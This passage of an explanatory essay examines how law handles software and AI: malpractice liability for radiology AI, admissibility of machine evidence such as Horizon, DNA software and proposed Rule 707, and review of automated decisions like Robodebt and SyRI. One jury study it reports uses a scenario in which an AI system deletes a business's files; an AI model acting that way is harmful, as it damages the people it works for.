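They can also avoid AI altogether. Suppose a group of radiologists misses 100 bleeds without AI, every patient sues, and jurors decide as they did in the experiment. The radiologists lose about 56 cases. With AI they miss only 80, but the software had flagged 60 of those. They lose about 45 of the 60 cases in which they rejected a warning and about 10 of the other 20, or 55 in all. AI has prevented 20 missed bleeds, but the radiologists lose only one fewer case. If the software costs more than they save on that case, fear of lawsuits gives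 them no reason to buy it.

### Suing the maker and dividing the blame

A patient can also sue the company that made the software. Under strict product liability, a maker must pay for harm that a defective product causes, however careful the maker was. But proving the defect is hard. Under American law, a defect can be in a product's manufacture, its design or the information supplied with it, while under EU law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. As Wei and colleagues point out, a maker could argue that software which misses a tumour performs poorly but is not unsafe. All diagnostic tools miss something, so a single miss is weak evidence of a defect. A patient would have a better case if the maker knew that its software did badly on older scanners and failed to warn hospitals.

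Such claims have been rare in Europe: Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 litigated product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. Complex technology makes these cases expensive, so an injured patient may find it easier to sue the doctor even when the software was at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) that a new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers AI products released from 9 December 2026. No American state has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products, and preemption can block some claims against makers of federally approved devices.

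If several people or companies are at fault, jurors may have to divide the blame, and some want to give part of it to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to judge two accidents each, from a set that included a harmful weight-loss plan and an AI system that deleted a business's files. Participants divided the blame among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame in at least one case.

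The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received more than this arithmetic explains.

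Two participants started from the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies their final answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming the user has no money.

| | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Final fault of victim, deployer and user | 10%, 55%, 35% | 25%, 30%, 45% |
| Victim receives if the deployer pays only its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
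| Victim receives if the deployer must also cover the user's share | $90,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability, which makes the deployer cover the user's share when both were careless. This protects victims when the user cannot pay, but it does not protect them if jurors shift blame onto them. It can also be harsh on a small company that was only slightly at fault. The researchers found little sign that jurors would invent fault to help a victim collect. When participants learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentages of fault could greatly change the payment, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold for that change, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only of proportional rules.

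Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that replaced the state's earlier AI Act and divides fault among developers and deployers according to each one's share of responsibility. It applies only to claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over consequential decisions that automated technology materially influenced. If a lender's software unlawfully disadvantaged one ethnic group, for example, a court might put 70% of the fault on the developer that trained it and 30% on the lender that ignored complaints. Both have a reason to check for discrimination, because neither can count on the other to take all the blame. A patient with an ordinary malpractice claim over a missed bleed could not rely on this rule.

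### Signs that lawsuits are failing

Most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record, as Penn State notes, so other hospitals can't learn from them whether to buy the software. Claims that go to court can take years. Juries have returned verdicts on driver-assistance systems in cars, but those verdicts are of little help in determining when a radiologist may reject a warning.

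The older cases show how long a ruling can take. The barges sank in 1928 and the appeal court ruled in 1932. Helling's doctors found her glaucoma in 1968, and the Washington court decided in 1974 that they were liable. It then sent the case back for a trial on damages. Radios and pressure tests changed little in the meantime. An AI supplier may replace its software several times in six years, so a judge could rule on a version that no hospital still uses.

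Anyone who has left the question to the courts can watch for these problems without waiting for a judgment.

| Problem | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Few cases | Hospitals report harm involving AI, but hardly any patients sue |
| Secret settlements | Insurers pay claims involving AI, but no published judgment explains what the doctor should have done |
| Defensive use | Doctors reject fewer warnings and order more scans without finding more disease |
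| Avoidance | Hospitals leave well-tested software unused and mention liability as the reason |
| Late answers | Judgments concern software that suppliers have already withdrawn |

A legislature can deal with some of this while leaving the decisions to judges and juries. It could require malpractice insurers to publish anonymous summaries of settled claims, including what the software reported and what the doctor did, and require hospitals to record the software version and its output for every scan. Berz argues that courts may already draw conclusions against a party that controlled such records but failed to keep or disclose them. That gives hospitals a reason to keep the records, but it helps only the patients who sue.

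## Deciding whether a court may rely on a machine's output as proof

Records from a hospital's software can help an injured patient only if the judge accepts them as evidence. The stakes are higher in a criminal trial, because a machine's reading may be the main proof against the defendant. A legal system can treat such a reading in four ways.

| Rule | Who has to show what | Example |
|---|---|---|
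| Exclude it | Neither side may use it | Polygraph results in most American trials |
| Admit it after expert proof | The party relying on the machine shows that its method is reliable | Software that interprets mixed DNA samples |
| Admit it on a certificate | That party files a signed statement about the device or its use, and the other side can object | An English speed camera's record |
| Presume it correct | The other side has to point to a sign of a fault | Accounts from the British Post Office's Horizon software |

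Admissibility rules determine whether a court may consider a machine's output at all, but a judge or jury can still give admitted output little weight. Requiring expert proof in every case is slow and expensive. Presuming that the machine worked properly avoids that delay and expense, but it leaves the search for faults to someone who may have no access to the machine.

### The polygraph and the tests for new science

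James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, DC, wanted an expert to testify that a blood-pressure test showed he was telling the truth. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court refused because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. This standard spares judges from assessing the science themselves, but it keeps out a sound new method until enough specialists adopt it. The result also depends on which specialists the court counts, because professional polygraph examiners accept the polygraph more readily than research psychologists do.

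American courts have largely kept polygraph results out, although some states admit them if both sides agree beforehand. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a complete ban in military trials, even for a defendant who wanted to use a result in his favour. Its main reason was that experts disagreed about whether the polygraph was reliable. Four of the nine justices added that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, an objection that would apply even to an accurate lie detector.

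In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts, though New York and some other states still use it. Under Daubert, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A federal court could therefore admit the output of new software that has excellent test results but few users, while a state court using Frye could exclude it.

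### How breath tests and speed cameras became proof

English law divides the work in drink-driving cases so that courts don't have to repeat the scientific argument in every trial. Parliament set a limit of 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, so the court need not decide whether the driver was impaired. A government minister must approve each type of device before the police may use it for evidence. At the police station, the device checks itself against a sample of known strength, the driver breathes into it twice, and only the lower reading counts.

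The printout and an officer's certificate can then serve as evidence. The driver must receive a copy and can insist that the officer come to court. In *Cracknell v Willis*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that drivers may also challenge the breath-testing device with evidence of how little they drank. The court has to settle only a narrow dispute about one reading.

Speed cameras work under a similar scheme of ministerial approval and certificates, and some of them produce photographs that a driver can use to check the recorded speed. These cameras photograph a car twice, half a second apart, as it crosses painted lines. If the car moved 10 metres between the two photographs, it was travelling at 20 metres a second, or about 45 miles an hour. A driver accused of doing 60 could do that calculation without expert help.

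Approving a type of device does not guarantee that the police maintain each one properly. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted a breath-test device called the Alcotest after experts had read its source code. The court ordered the maker to correct a programming error and told prosecutors to hand over calibration documents. Ten years later, in *State v. Cassidy*, the same court ruled more than 20,000 readings inadmissible because a police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating the devices. Calibration records made it possible to identify the affected drivers, who would otherwise each have had to discover the problem alone.

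### DNA software and access to the code

A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people who handled it. Software can estimate whether a suspect was one of them by calculating a likelihood ratio:

**Likelihood ratio = chance of this DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of it if an unknown person contributed instead**

If, before the test, 30,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA, a ratio of 300,000 makes the odds 10 to 1 that it came from the suspect, a probability of about 91%. The ratio therefore does not mean that the suspect is 300,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. Even if the DNA is the suspect's, it does not show when or why the suspect touched the gun.

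The ratio also depends on the program. In a New York murder case in 2016, the two leading programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, gave different results on whether the defendant's DNA could be in a mixture. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory had not validated the program under its own working conditions.

Defence lawyers have asked to see the source code, and makers have replied that it is a trade secret. A California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in *People v. Chubbs* (2015), but a New Jersey appeals court ordered access in *State v. Pickett* (2021), subject to confidentiality. In New York, a federal judge gave a defence expert access to the city laboratory's own program. The expert found a function that could discard some data without the user's knowledge.

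Reading the code can reveal a step like that, but it does not show how often the program gets the answer wrong. To measure that, someone has to run the program on mixtures that resemble the sample in the case and whose contributors are known. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president considered such programs well supported for mixtures of up to three people, if the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court nevertheless admitted a STRmix result for a man who had supposedly contributed 7%. Judges who rely on a program's general reputation can easily miss limits like this.

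### Horizon and the computer that was always right

English law once barred computer records from evidence unless the party using them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record (Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, section 69). This could be easy to show. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills were reliable.

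In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, advised repealing section 69. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

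The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran the Post Office's branches and had to repay any losses for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and prosecuted them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault. That evidence was in technical records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, which was also the prosecutor. The Post Office accused Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000, and she asked repeatedly for more data before her trial in 2010. Days before the trial, the Post Office's legal department received a report of a Horizon bug that had affected other branches, but nobody passed it to her lawyers. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while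 pregnant.

The output of a generally reliable system can still be poor proof of a crime. Suppose that 10,000 branches each file one account a month, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of every 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If there are also 18 real thefts a year, the software creates 12 of the 30 shortfalls, or 40%. The courts saw only the branches with shortfalls, so Horizon's good performance elsewhere was little help in judging whether a defendant was guilty.

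The Ministry of Justice says hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted, and Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, gives a figure of over 900. The first major correction came in a civil case brought by a group of sub-postmasters. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

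Hundreds of other convictions remained, and many people were unwilling or unable to appeal. Parliament therefore passed an Act in 2024 that quashed convictions without a court examining each one. This was much faster, but it probably cleared some people who had stolen money. The Act did not cover convictions involving Capture, an earlier Post Office program. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reported that the Post Office was still contesting an appeal in a Capture case.

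### Where British reform stands

The government asked for views on the presumption in early 2025. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as breathalyser readouts. That description fits breathalysers poorly, because they calculate a figure from a chemical or optical measurement. The better reason to exclude them is that they already have their own system of approval and checks.

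In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. In March she offered a more flexible version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals after the minister indicated that the government would act through the rules of criminal procedure.

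Those rules had not changed the presumption by late 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft amendments on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers, and warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer was working. But the next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which mostly came into force on 5 October, did not change the relevant part of the rules.

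Even if the draft takes effect, it may not remove the presumption. Its stated purpose is to encourage lawyers to comply with existing law on hearsay (statements made outside court), including a section that expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Criminal rules would not help people in civil cases either. In 2007 Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer, lost a civil case brought by the Post Office over a shortfall of about £26,000 and had to pay about £321,000 in legal costs as well. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, asked the minister in March to change the civil rules too.

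Other countries have stricter rules. Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that, according to the minister's own letter, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols and France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He added that the criminal courts in both countries still function.

However, restoring section 69 alone might not have protected the sub-postmasters. The Post Office could call a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon worked, and did so at Misra's trial. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Making the Post Office disclose the known bugs would have helped Misra more than making it produce a witness.

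### The stalled American rule

American law has a different gap. An expert who relies on AI must satisfy Rule 702, but the rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". A party can also use a certificate to show that a record came from a particular machine, but the certificate does not show that the machine was right. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes a starker example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

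Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements, in substance the Daubert test, to machine output offered without an expert. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony.

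Opponents objected to the draft rule for different reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that its term "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include a computer printout. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others thought it premature. In testimony published by US Courts (2026), one witness reported searching the case law and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A search of reported judgments could easily miss this, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas.

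Another objection was that a rule explaining how to admit AI evidence without an expert might encourage lawyers to try it, even though the other side can't cross-examine a program. The committee's redraft, completed in May 2026, reduces that risk by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence and requires the party offering the evidence to give notice.

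The committee did not send this version out for comment. It planned to consult technical and legal experts in the autumn and then decide whether the rule was needed. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin reports that the states have not agreed on a solution either. Until someone adopts a rule, a defendant has to rely on general objections, for example that the witness doesn't know enough to vouch for the software or that the evidence would mislead the jury.

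### When a presumption is safe

The redraft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge about training data, validation, records, independent evaluation and access for the other side. These questions are also useful outside American courts, because a legislature could ask them before allowing courts to presume that a type of machine is correct.

| Condition | What to require | Sign that it is missing |
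|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Someone other than the maker or user has tested this version on cases like the one in court | The only evidence of accuracy comes from the supplier |
| Records of known errors | The operator logs faults, repairs, calibration and software changes, and keeps the data needed to repeat the result | Nobody can say which version produced the reading |
| Access for the other side | The defendant receives the relevant logs without having to prove a fault first, and an expert can test the system | The court asks the defendant to identify the fault before it will order disclosure |
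| A realistic way to rebut it | The defendant can afford a check that might reveal the error, such as a second sample | Hardly any challenge succeeds, even after the supplier has admitted faults |

Access is the condition courts most easily overlook. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, says that courts often refuse requests for disclosure about computer evidence, and calls for more resources for the defence. The logs that would have helped Misra were of little use without someone who could read them.

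These conditions need not overwhelm the courts. Suppose prosecutors bring 40,000 breath-test cases a year and an expert costs £1,000 per case. Calling an expert in every case would cost £40 million. Sending every driver the calibration record might cost £5 a case, or £200,000. If the record or the driver's account raised real doubt in 400 cases, calling an expert in those would add £400,000. The total would be £600,000, or 1.5% of the cost of calling an expert in every case.

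A system that meets only some of the conditions can still produce useful evidence, but the party relying on it should have to prove that it works. AI software changes more often than a breath-test device, so approval of one version is weak evidence that the next one works. The legislature could suspend the presumption after a significant update until an independent body has tested the new version. Until then, a court would treat the software's output like any other new scientific evidence, and the prosecution would need an expert.

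## Reviewing automated decisions made by public authorities

A court that doubts a machine's output can refuse to accept it as proof. If a public authority has already acted on the output, for example by stopping a benefit or refusing a visa, the person affected can seek judicial review. If the court finds that the authority acted unlawfully, it usually quashes the decision, and the authority has to decide again.

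For an automated decision, the review comes down to five questions.

| What the court asks | When the authority is likely to lose | Case that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the authority have legal power to decide this way? | No statute allows a computer to decide, or the software applies a different test from the one in the statute | Robodebt (Australia) |
| Did anyone actually decide? | The statute names an official, and that official never considered the matter | *Pintarich* (Australia) |
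| Did the authority give reasons? | Its reasons do not explain the result | *Loomis* (Wisconsin) |
| Could the person answer? | The person could not see or challenge what counted against them | SyRI (Netherlands) |
| Did the authority know enough about its tool? | Nobody checked whether the tool was reliable or biased | *Bridges* (England and Wales) |

Justice Michelle Gordon of the High Court of Australia uses a similar checklist in her *Opening Remarks* to an administrative law conference (Gordon, 2026). She adds that the first thing to settle is what task the statute sets and who is legally responsible for the result.

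### Legal power and a real decision

Statutes usually give a decision to a named official. If a computer makes the decision instead, a UK court might regard that as unlawful delegation, as Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns. Australia has a firmer rule for new laws. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Many Australian statutes supply that authority by treating a computer's decision as the official's own.

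An official's signature does not always ensure that a person has exercised judgement. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that many government systems are only partly automated, so the risk is often that the person involved trusts the output too much. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, note that UK law strongly protects the discretion of whoever holds a statutory power. An official who approves every recommendation may therefore have given up that discretion while appearing to exercise it. Proving this is difficult without records such as approval logs, which most claimants will never see. If a log shows that one official approved 300 refusals in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, a judge could reasonably infer that nobody considered them.

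*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how someone who relies on a machine's output can also lose out over the question. Mr Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office tax and interest, and had asked it to waive the interest. An officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest, by the end of January 2015. He paid on time, but the office then told him he still owed most of the interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

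The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two votes to one. The majority held that making a decision normally requires both reaching a conclusion mentally and expressing it outwardly. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter expressed no decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to change as automated systems took over the work of officials.

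The majority's test protects public money from a clerk's mistake, but it also lets an authority disown a generous letter that its own system produced, even after the recipient has acted on it. If the letter is harsh, the recipient may have to show that someone made a decision before a court can quash it. Legislatures can prevent both problems by providing that a system's output binds the authority until the authority corrects it.

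### Secret methods in Wisconsin and The Hague

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered risk scores from COMPAS, a tool whose workings were a trade secret. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

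Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of a score without knowing how the software weighed each factor. He also objected that the score described groups of similar offenders rather than him, and that it considered sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence.

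The court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Every report containing a score must include warnings that the maker keeps the weights secret, that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders, and that the tool needs regular monitoring and adjustment.

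These limits are weaker than they look. A defendant who can see the inputs can correct a wrong number of past arrests but cannot argue that the software gives youth too much weight. A judge who reads that a score may be too high for minority offenders is not told by how much and so cannot correct it. The requirement for independent reasons is easy to meet, because a judge can find something else to mention in nearly all offenders' records. No appeal court can tell how long the sentence would have been without the score.

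In 2020, a Dutch court ruled that the state had to bear the consequences of keeping a fraud-detection system secret. The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined government records, including those on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts, to identify people whom inspectors should investigate for fraud. A flag did not by itself stop anyone's benefits. The government kept the risk model and indicators secret, and did not automatically tell people that they had been flagged. Civil-rights organisations were able to sue the state without finding a person who had been wrongly flagged.

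In February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But the government had disclosed too little for the court to verify that the intrusion was proportionate, or for people to defend themselves. The government did not appeal.

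Neither court could inspect the method before it, but the Wisconsin defendant lost because he could not show that the score was wrong, while the Dutch state lost because it could not show that its system was fair. Part of the difference is legal. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) observe in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era* that Australians challenging welfare software at the time could not use the Dutch argument, because Australia has no federal human rights charter. Even without a charter, a legislature can shift the burden by requiring authorities to prove that a tool works, or by entitling people to an explanation that they can challenge. UK benefits regulations already entitle claimants to a written explanation of decisions that carry a right of appeal, as Counsel's *Good decision-making* explains. An agency that cannot explain its software's result may therefore lose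 for that reason alone.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme later called Robodebt to claim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The software was simple, and its error was in the arithmetic.

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for a whole year or a long period of employment. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, it treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt, unless the person proved otherwise.

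Suppose a benefit is worth $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| For each fortnight on the benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
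| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,200** |

Averaging income would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. But people claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

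Before 2015, officials also used averages, but staff looked into discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work, which made debts very cheap to raise, and left former claimants to find payslips, sometimes several years old. Someone who could not disprove the computer's figure was likely to have to pay it, as happened under the presumption that protected the Post Office's Horizon software. According to figures before the Federal Court, the government had claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, roughly $4,000 each, and had collected about $751 million of it.

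The scheme failed the first of the five questions. The statute made a debt depend on actual fortnightly income, which an average did not show. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The scheme continued because his rulings bound the government only in the individual case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not cite them. An appeal to the tribunal's higher level would have produced a published ruling, but the department did not appeal, so it could accept each defeat and keep sending notices. Most recipients never appealed. Many assumed that the government's figure was right, and a lawyer would have cost more than the debt.

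Going to court was harder still, because the department could end a case by cancelling the debt. It did this after Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The organisation then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The government had claimed about $2,750 from her and had taken her tax refund to recover part of it. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. Days later it conceded Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the demand was invalid.

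A class action followed. The government agreed to repay what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay $112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal". No judge ruled on the scheme's legality after a contested hearing. The courts stopped Robodebt only because one claimant with free lawyers had a case that the government could not avoid.

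### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Better access to courts would not always have been enough. By early estimates, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud or serious error in claiming childcare allowances. It used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay everything. For example, a family that received €10,000 and could not document its own €200 contribution might owe the full €10,000.

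Unlike most Robodebt recipients, many of these parents reached the courts. The country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The software helped select the victims, but the harsh reading of the law came from officials and judges. A human reviewer applying that reading would have reached the same result.

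### The duty to know your tool

English law has a doctrine that could address such problems before an authority relies on a tool in thousands of cases. It comes from a dispute in Tameside, where a newly elected council decided in 1976 to keep its grammar schools and so had to select pupils for them within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to adopt its predecessor's scheme for comprehensive schools.

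The House of Lords ruled against the Secretary of State. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Since February 2026, UK data protection law has given people specific safeguards against significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but not against decisions in which a person is meaningfully involved. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026) argues that the *Tameside* duty of inquiry can help fill this gap. If AI materially influences an official's decision, the authority should look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far it has to look would depend on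 the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

Later cases have made *Tameside* hard to rely on. The authority chooses what to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The missing information must have been so central that deciding without it was irrational; it is not enough that more inquiries would have been sensible. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is adequate where AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk.

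Samiul Huq replies that the courts do not need a new standard. What counts as essential information already depends on the circumstances, and a system's reliability becomes essential information once an authority relies substantially on that system.

Three hypothetical councils use software to pick out benefit claims for fraud investigation. The first never asked how often the software is wrong, the second accepted the supplier's figures from another country, and the third tested the software on its own past cases. Under either Craig's or Huq's approach, the first would probably lose a legal challenge and the third would probably win. The two approaches may lead to different results for the second. A judge using the present standard could say that a local test would have been desirable but that some reasonable council might have trusted the supplier. Craig's more searching review would make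 that answer much harder to defend. Judges can adopt Huq's approach now without departing from precedent, but it gives councils less warning of how much testing a court will expect.

The duty to promote equality is already stricter. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition at public events. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the police had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether the technology had been trained on unbiased data. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased, only that the police had not checked properly. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the only consequence of the supplier's secrecy for the authority was a warning label.

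It is less clear how the duty to inquire applies to tools that prepare material for an official without recommending anything. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which concerns one such use, accepts that faster, cheaper processing is a good aim given the backlog of asylum cases. When the UK Home Office tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, its staff found that 9% were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An official who reads only the summary might refuse someone asylum because it omitted the threat they had fled. An authority that knew that rate could hardly claim to have informed itself properly unless it required officials to check the transcript.

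### Australia's argument in 2026

Robodebt left Australia with a dispute about whether ordinary administrative law is enough for automated government decisions. Gordon thinks its requirements of legality, fairness and reasons matter more under new pressures. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, thinks automation needs its own statute. In September 2026, Chaney introduced a bill to carry out two of the royal commission's recommendations, for a legal framework and a monitoring body. Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted both but had not implemented either, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026).

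Aged care was the immediate cause of the dispute. An assessor interviews an older person at home and records the answers, and the Integrated Assessment Tool then determines the level of support. Assessors cannot change the result, even when they consider it clinically inappropriate. In June the responsible minister, Sam Rae, defended this, saying that the rules "have to apply to everybody equally" and that people could seek a review afterwards (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). Aged Care Guide reports that the government had not trialled the algorithm before introducing it, and had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before removing assessors' power to override it.

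The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair. Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* notes that Robodebt sent debt notices without anyone considering the individual, while aged care still begins with a conversation. The health department also says the tool applies fixed rules and does not use AI. Fixed rules make its results easier to reproduce, but Robodebt used them too.

The legal difference between Robodebt and the aged-care system may matter more to a court. Robodebt's averaging conflicted with the statute, but if valid rules prescribe the aged-care calculation, a judge may find a result lawful even when an experienced assessor thinks it is wrong. An ombudsman can go further and criticise poor administration that is legal. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth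 Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Chaney had already criticised the planned fix for covering only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care.

Chaney's bill would require notice to the people affected, human override for high-risk decisions and a quick right of review. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to the parliamentary tracker in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The register would also help the courts, because nobody can challenge a system without knowing that it exists. Even without the bill, organisations covered by federal privacy law, including government agencies, must describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December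 2026, as the Attorney-General's Department notes. But claimants will not learn from a general statement in a privacy policy whether software decided their own case.

### When the judge uses AI

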